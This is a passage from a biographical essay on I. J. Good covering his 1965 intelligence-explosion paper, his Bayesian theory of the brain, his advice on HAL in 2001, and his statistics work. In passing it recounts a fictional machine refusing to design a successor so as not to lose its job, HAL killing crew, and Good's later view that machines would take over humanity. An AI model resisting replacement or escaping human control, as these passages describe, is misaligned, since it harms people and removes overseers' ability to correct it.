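Good developed his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963, while at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and revised it slightly in May 1964. The paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defines this as a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

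Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human. Humans would have designed the first such machine, so it should be able to design a better one. The better machine could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

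The definition supports the first step well, but not the claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Each new machine might be only slightly better than the last, or much harder to design, and Good offers no estimate of either. He does answer two other objections. In a science fiction story, a machine refused to design its successor because it didn't want to lose its job, and Good replied that it could add new equipment to itself instead. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought that anyone who could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent for twice the price.

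Good says much less about docility. His condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it is partly circular, because they would have to trust its advice before they knew how to control it. Barrat points out that writers who quote the passage often leave out both this condition and the opening sentence about survival.

Good also tried to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, so Good called that amount a "keynes" and valued the machine at a million keynes. He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might make the human race redundant. Simulating every neuron in a brain at $10 each would cost about $100 billion, and he doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million. He also asked whether a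 machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle one when it became obsolete.

### A theory of the brain

Much of the paper concerns how such a machine might work. Good expected it to use a very large artificial neural network, with many parts operating at once, and suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters to save wiring. He based the theory on the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that neurons which are repeatedly active together form a "cell assembly", whose activity corresponds to a thought. Good added smaller groups, called subassemblies, which several assemblies can share. When someone unconsciously notices a few features of a cow, those features activate subassemblies, and enough active subassemblies can set off the full assembly for "cow".

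Good treated memory as a problem in Bayesian statistics. Each memory starts with some probability of being the right one. Each clue then raises or lowers the logarithm of that probability according to the information it provides, with further terms for clues that interact. This resembles the way Hut 8 added up scores in decibans. Good suggested that the brain might do the sum physically, with the subassemblies shared by a clue and a memory representing the information that the clue provides. He slightly preferred a version based on how strongly one event tends to cause another.

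He even expressed the meaning of a statement as a weight of evidence. Let A be the assembly that becomes dominant next in the listener's brain. For every possible A, and with the listener's state of mind held fixed, he proposed calculating

log [P(A | the listener hears that the statement is true)/P(A | the listener hears that it is false)].

Suppose the thought of an umbrella has probability 0.2 of coming next if a person hears that it is raining, and 0.01 if they hear that it isn't. The ratio is 20, or 13 decibans. The deciban values for all the thoughts that might follow represent what the statement means to that person. Replacing the statement with its denial changes the sign of every value.

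Good thought that the brain stores meanings because doing so saves space. If each idea can be worded in a hundred ways, storing its meaning takes a hundredth of the space needed to store every wording, and linking two ideas by meaning takes one connection instead of 10,000. A machine could learn meanings from reward and punishment, much as a child does, so its designers would not have to solve every problem of semantics first. He proposed that each connection in the network should have a small chance of becoming one step stronger when it contributed to success, and a small chance of becoming one step weaker after a period without use. If the chances were large, the network would change too quickly to be useful.

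Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. His choice of neural networks has held up better, since they are now the basis of the leading AI systems.

Until then, he expected the best results from people and machines working closely together, and chess was a convenient way to study this. At Oxford he worked on what he called a five-year plan for chess programming. In the 1965 paper he recommended shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, with Black's arrangement mirroring White's. This would stop a program from beating a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap, a win he thought would be "a hollow victory".

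### Advising Stanley Kubrick

Good became an adviser to Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer, HAL, kills members of the crew. Kubrick was preparing the film in September 1965, and the BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* reproduces a memo in which he asked a colleague to find someone in England, preferably through IBM, to advise on dialogue and jargon. The memo doesn't name Good, but he was then at Oxford and had worked for IBM.

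Virginia Tech's obituary says that Good went briefly to Hollywood in 1967 to advise on Kubrick's film. A photograph printed with Banks's interview shows him at the studios in Borehamwood, north of London, with Frederick Ordway, another of the film's advisers. In *What was HAL?*, Abrams (2017) dates the main shooting from December 1965 to July 1966, when Good could easily have come from Oxford. By 1967 Kubrick was busy with special effects and narration. Good may also have gone to Hollywood, but the evidence for Borehamwood is stronger.

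Longterm Wiki reproduces a Smithsonian article that credits Good, rather than Kubrick or his co-writer Arthur C. Clarke, with creating HAL. This probably gives Good too much credit, since Abrams, who worked in Kubrick's archive, describes a February 1966 script about HAL that Kubrick seems to have written mostly alone.

### "Survival" or "extinction"

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. In it he recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He wrote that "we are lemmings", and he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over.

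The statement is known through Barrat, who got a copy after Good's death from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend. Pendleton had already told him from memory that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. Barrat is careless with some facts about Good's life, placing him in "Hut 18" and dating the Perceptron evaluation to 1960. But he quotes the statement directly and explains how he obtained it, which makes it more reliable than his summary of Good's career. When Virginia Tech reissued three pages of Good's paper in 2005, it kept the word "survival" in the first sentence, as a reprint normally would.

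Barrat calls the statement a U-turn. Good had certainly changed his mind about what was desirable, since in 1965 he had wanted the machine built early. But he was already aware of the danger. Some forty years earlier, at IBM, he had raised the possibility of extermination.

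## What were Good's main works in statistics, and what did he do at Virginia Tech?

Good did most of his best-known statistics before he became a professor of the subject. He wrote his first book at Manchester, and his papers on forecasts, species and Fourier analysis date from his years at GCHQ. According to Virginia Tech's obituary, he developed his Bayesian ideas in his spare time at GCHQ.

### Probability and the Weighing of Evidence

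Good wrote nearly all of *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), a 119-page book, in 1947. Cambridge University Press turned it down, and Charles Griffin eventually published it. In his curriculum vitae, Good calls it the first book on subjective probability, though not the first publication on the subject.

MacTutor quotes a review by A. H. Copeland that sets out Good's argument. Good held that every application of probability theory depends at some point on someone's judgement of a probability. His theory therefore starts with comparisons between beliefs. Someone may believe more strongly that it will rain tomorrow than that a certain horse will win, yet be unable to say how either belief compares with a third. Any numbers they give their beliefs must agree with the comparisons they have made, so they can't put rain at 0.6 and the horse at 0.7.

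Copeland thought Good's book a significant contribution whether or not one agreed with it. The American statistician L. J. Savage, who was writing a book on the foundations of statistics, visited Good in London in 1951 or 1952. He later called Good's book "a landmark" in the revival of subjective probability, a remark quoted in Good's curriculum vitae. Cox considers the book Good's most important publication.

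R. A. Fisher, an opponent of Bayesian methods, told Good that he found the book interesting, but they fell out briefly in November 1954. While both were discussing a lecture by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, Good remarked that any supposedly objective procedure, even Fisher's, threw away information. Good told Banks that he had meant this largely as a compliment. Fisher stood up, white in the face, and told Good to keep to the lecture, and that evening he called him an upstart.

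### Paying for honest forecasts

A client who pays for a forecast wants the forecaster's true opinion, but a simple payment can encourage exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and the client pays £1 times the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The forecaster would earn an average of 58p by saying 70% (70p if it rains and 30p if it doesn't), but an average of 70p by saying 100%.

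Good proposed a solution in *Rational Decisions*, a lecture he gave to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 and published in 1952. The client should pay according to the logarithm of the probability. If the forecaster believes p and says q, the expected payment is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Its slope as q changes is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p, so the forecaster expects to earn the most by stating the probability they believe. Using logarithms to base 2 and adding 1 makes the amounts easier to read, because a forecast of 50% then earns nothing. On this scale, the forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects to gain 0.12 by saying so and to lose 0.10 by saying 90%. Anyone who says 100% and is wrong loses an infinite amount.

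Good said that the meteorologist Glenn Brier had published a different solution a year earlier. Brier's penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%, so honesty is again best. The main practical difference is that a wrong forecast of 100% incurs a penalty of only 1. Good's version is more closely connected to information theory, because the expected payment to an honest forecaster, apart from any added constant, is minus the entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty.

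The editors of *Breakthroughs in Statistics* reprinted the paper in 1992, with an introduction by Dennis Lindley, another leading Bayesian.

### How common are things nobody has seen?

Turing's work on the naval indicators had raised the problem of estimating the probability of something rare, or even something not yet observed. Good (1953) gave a method for doing this with animal species and words in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*. He wrote that Turing had suggested the main formula and deserved "a very large part of the credit".

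Take a sample of N words in which n₁ different words occur once, n₂ occur twice, and so on. The chance that the next word will be a new one is about n₁/N. A word that has occurred r times has a probability of about r*/N, where

r* = (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁/nᵣ.

Suppose a 1,000-word sample has 120 different words that occur once and 40 that occur twice. The chance that the next word is new is about 120/1,000, or 0.12. For a word seen once, the adjusted count r* is 2 × 40/120, or about 0.67, so its probability is about 0.00067, compared with 0.001 from dividing 1 by 1,000.

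One can see why by removing each of the 1,000 words in turn and looking for it among the other 999. In 120 cases the word isn't there, which suggests that about 12% of further words will be new. In 80 cases (two for each of the 40 words that occur twice), it is there exactly once. The words seen once should therefore make up about 8% of further text, and dividing this equally among the 120 of them gives each a probability of about 0.00067.

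Good's proof used Bayes' theorem. He imagined choosing a species at random from the whole population and finding that it occurs r times in the sample. Its expected frequency in the population is exactly (r + 1)/(N + 1), multiplied by the expected number of species that occur r + 1 times in a sample of N + 1 and divided by the expected number that occur r times in a sample of N. The formula is approximate only because it must use the observed numbers in place of the expected ones.

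The raw formula works poorly when the numbers of species are small. In a sample of 15,609 moths from a light trap, 35 species occurred once, 11 twice, 15 three times and 14 four times. The formula treats a species caught twice as if it had been caught 4.1 times, and one caught three times as if it had been caught 3.7 times. Good therefore smoothed the numbers first, for example by drawing a curve through their square roots by eye, which reduced the 4.1 to a sensible 2.1.

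His other examples had more practical uses. A sample of 43,989 words from American newspapers contained 6,001 different words. A foreigner who learned them all would still not know about 6.7% of the words they met, or 11.6% if they learned only the 3,025 that occurred at least twice. Good also counted the openings of 385 games in the *British Chess Magazine*, treating two as the same if the first three moves on each side matched. A player who knew all 174 openings in the sample could expect to recognise about 67% of the openings in future games.

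In 1956 Good and George Toulmin extended the method to predict how many new species a larger sample would contain. Cox says the problem later took a more popular form, the question of how many words Shakespeare knew but did not use. In *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, Gale and Sampson recommend the method to linguists and speech researchers. They warn that the usual alternatives, dividing each count by the sample size or adding a small number to every count, can be wildly inaccurate.

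### The fast Fourier transform

Good had learned the discrete Fourier transform from Turing. For a sequence of 15 numbers, it measures the strength of 15 waves. Calculating each strength uses all 15 numbers, so the direct method takes 225 multiplications.

Good found a way to save work in computing a Fourier transform when its length is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 3 × 5. Each position from 0 to 14 has a different pair of remainders when divided by 3 and by 5 (position 7 has remainders 1 and 2), so the 15 numbers fit into a grid with 3 rows and 5 columns. The direct method multiplies the number at position j, for wave k, by a factor representing jk/15 of a turn. Since 1/15 = 2/3 − 3/5, this is 2jk/3 of a turn minus 3jk/5 of a turn. Whole turns make no difference, so the first part depends only on remainders by 3 and the second only on remainders by 5. One can then transform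 the columns and rows separately. Five transforms of length 3 take 45 multiplications and three of length 5 take 75, which makes 120, or 15 × (3 + 5).

He got the idea from a method that the statistician Frank Yates used to analyse experiments, and saw in 1956 how to extend it. That December the American statistician John Tukey visited him in Cheltenham, and Good told him about it briefly over dinner. Good also meant to tell the physicist Richard Garwin over dinner in September 1957, but didn't like to change the subject because Garwin was so enthusiastic about his own experiments. Good published the method in 1958.

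James Cooley and Tukey published their own fast Fourier transform in 1965, and it became the famous one partly because Garwin promoted it. Their method also works when the factors are the same, so it can split 1,024 into ten factors of 2, which Good's grid cannot do, but it needs some extra multiplications between the stages. Good (2003), in *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List*, says his paper "inspired" them to rediscover a somewhat different method. He also told Banks that his was the only earlier paper they cited, and that both sides at first thought the methods were the same. The conversation and the citation make some influence likely, but Cooley and Tukey's method was not a version of Good's, and Carl Friedrich Gauss had anticipated at least part of it more than a century earlier.

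### Putting a probability on the prior

*The Estimation of Probabilities* (1965), which Good worked on at the Institute for Defense Analyses, deals with data too sparse for ordinary methods. A table that classifies people in several ways at once can easily have more cells than there are people. An empty cell does not mean that no such people exist.

The Cambridge philosopher W. E. Johnson had suggested adding a constant, k, to every count. If a category occurs n times in N observations and there are t categories, its estimated probability is (n + k)/(N + tk). A larger k makes the estimates more nearly equal. Johnson's estimate for one category ignores how the other observations are divided among the remaining categories, and Good thought it should take this into account.

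Suppose someone draws 12 counters from a bag containing four colours, replacing each one, and six are red. If the other colours occur twice each, they look about equally common, which suggests a large k. If one of them occurs six times and the other two never occur, a small k looks better. Good gave k a probability distribution and used the data to update it. For a simple example, let k be either 1 or 10, with equal probability. With counts of 6, 2, 2 and 2, Bayes' theorem makes 10 about 2.4 times as probable as 1, and the estimated probability of red is 0.35. With counts of 6, 6, 0 and 0, 1 is about 14 times as probable as 10, and the estimate rises to 0.43, even though red makes up half of both samples.

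Statisticians now call this hierarchical Bayes, because it puts one prior on the probabilities and a second prior on the first. Good had suggested the idea in *Rational Decisions*, but acknowledged that the economist Leonid Hurwicz had published a similar example a few months earlier. The method lets the data correct a poor choice of k, but the answer is still not objective, because the second prior is a judgement. Savage, reviewing the book, quoted Good's line "we make no mockery of honest adhockery" and described Good's philosophy as eclectic.

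### Blacksburg

Virginia Polytechnic Institute invited Good to Blacksburg when his Oxford appointment was running out. He asked for double his pay and no teaching. The institute raised his pay by 67% and agreed to no teaching, and he started as a research professor of statistics in July 1967. On 19 November 1969 he became one of the university's first six University Professors, a title it changed to University Distinguished Professor in 1975. Cox reports that Good was said to have been, for a time, one of the two best-paid academics there. From 1970 to July 1989 the National Institutes of Health funded his work on estimating probabilities. Good put the total funding at more than a million dollars.

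Good taught few classes and had few doctoral students. According to Virginia Tech's *Legends*, his first doctoral student there was Ray Gaskins, who finished in 1972 and in 2018 set up a scholarship in both their names. Their main joint work began with a 1971 conference in Waterloo, Ontario, where someone asked two physicists what the most important statistical problem in their work was. They said it was deciding which bumps in a histogram were real.

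The difficulty is that a statistician who simply looks for the curve that makes the data most probable gets a useless answer. A curve with a narrow spike at every observation fits best, and making each spike half as wide and twice as high always improves the fit. Good and Gaskins instead looked for the curve that maximises

log-likelihood − roughness penalty,

where the log-likelihood measures the fit and the penalty grows as the curve becomes more jagged. A bump survives only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. This also has a Bayesian meaning, since subtracting a penalty from the log-likelihood is the same as starting with a prior that makes rough curves improbable.

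Virginia Tech's obituary credits Good with inventing penalized likelihood and calls it an almost universal tool in data mining. Good said that the mathematician E. T. Whittaker had anticipated the idea in work on smoothing data, so Banks's description of Good as its "rediscoverer and developer" is fairer.

Good also spent more time on philosophy. In 1967 he published a three-page proof that free evidence is worth having. Someone who has seen the evidence can still make the choice that looked best beforehand, so looking cannot lower the expected benefit, and it raises the expected benefit if the evidence might change the decision. Suppose a bet wins or loses £10 and the chance of winning is 0.4. It is best to decline the bet and gain nothing. With a free and perfectly reliable test of the outcome, one would bet only when sure of winning, and the expected gain would be £4.

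Good published a probabilistic theory of causation in 1961, after working on it during evenings and weekends for a year. When he returned to the subject in the 1990s, he thought he had overlooked the difference between an event that tends to be necessary for a later one and an event that tends to be sufficient for it. He hoped to apply this distinction to legal responsibility.

*Good Thinking* (1983) collects 23 of his more philosophical articles. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought the book probably contained more ideas than philosophers of probability had come up with since Peirce. Virginia Tech's *Extracts from reviews of Good Thinking*, which quotes him, is a page of praise, but its reviewers include Lindley and James Berger, both leading Bayesians. By 1983 Good's publication list had 1,517 entries, and by June 2003 it had 2,278. These figures exaggerate his research output, because he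 also numbered book reviews, remarks at meetings and jokes such as "A new method of catching a lion".

According to Good, the university ended his exemption from teaching shortly before he retired, asking him to teach two courses a year. He said he decided to leave, and that the university raised the number to four before anyone had seen his letter. He called himself "the guy who retired just before he was fired". He blamed the state government, which he said wanted to save money by encouraging well-paid professors without outside contracts to leave. He became emeritus in July 1994 and kept his office.

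### A compromise, and a slow reception

Good called himself a "Bayes/non-Bayes compromiser". Orthodox statisticians judge a method by how often it would mislead them in repeated use, while Bayesians ask how far the evidence should change the odds. Good used both approaches. He might calculate a Bayes factor for whether two classifications in a table are related, then work out how often chance alone would produce one at least as large. The second calculation gave a correct false-alarm rate even if his prior was poor.

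A strict Bayesian could object that this counts results nobody observed, and the Newmanry had once overestimated its odds by relying on such a probability. Good replied that orthodox statistics was mostly a collection of techniques rather than a philosophy. He could therefore use them without accepting that probability is only long-run frequency.

Cox says that British statisticians knew Good's work and respected its originality, but that it was too far from the mainstream for them to absorb easily. Most of them were working on biology, agriculture and the recovery of industry, where a theory of personal belief did not fit well. Cox thinks many of Good's ideas gained wide acceptance ten to twenty years later. Virginia Tech's obituary says non-Bayesian methods remained dominant until the early 1990s. Both can be right, since statisticians could adopt some of Good's ideas without becoming Bayesians.

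Good's habits probably contributed. He told Banks that people overlook ideas that appear in the wrong place, in too specific a form or with too little publicity, and gave his own work as an example. His 1956 paper on tables with small counts, which a journal had rejected in 1953, contained a special case of the EM algorithm, now a standard method for incomplete data. He admitted that it was hard to tell from such a paper whether its author had seen how widely the idea applied.

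### Honours

Good received these honours from learned and professional bodies after the war:

| Year | Honour |
|---|---|
| 1958 | Fellow, Institute of Mathematical Statistics |
| 1972 | Horsley Prize, Virginia Academy of Science (with Gaskins) |
| 1973 | Fellow, American Statistical Association |
| 1985 | Fellow, American Academy of Arts and Sciences |
| 1990 | Honorary Member, International Statistical Institute |
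| 1993 | Fellow, Virginia Academy of Science |
| 1998 | Computer Pioneer Award, IEEE Computer Society |
| 2004 | Honorary Fellow, Royal Statistical Society |

He also earned two higher doctorates, from Cambridge in 1963 and Oxford in 1964. His curriculum vitae gives all these dates. Amstat News' *Irving J. Good (1916–2009)* confirms those from 1958 to 1985, and MacTutor's *Honorary Fellowship of the Royal Statistical Society* confirms the last. The IEEE Computer Society gave him its award for his work on computers at Bletchley and Manchester, although he had told Banks that he did little work on the Manchester machine.

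The curriculum vitae also lists awards from two commercial publishers of biographical directories. The International Biographical Centre gave him its International Order of Merit in 1993. The American Biographical Institute named him a "Man of the Year" in 1993 and gave him its American Medal of Honor in 2002 and a "Congressional Medal of Excellence" in 2004. MacTutor lists the 2004 medal without naming the institute, so a reader could easily think it came from the United States Congress. Good declined to be the institute's "Most Admired Man of the Decade", which it had offered to about 300 men, because he considered the Order of Merit good enough.
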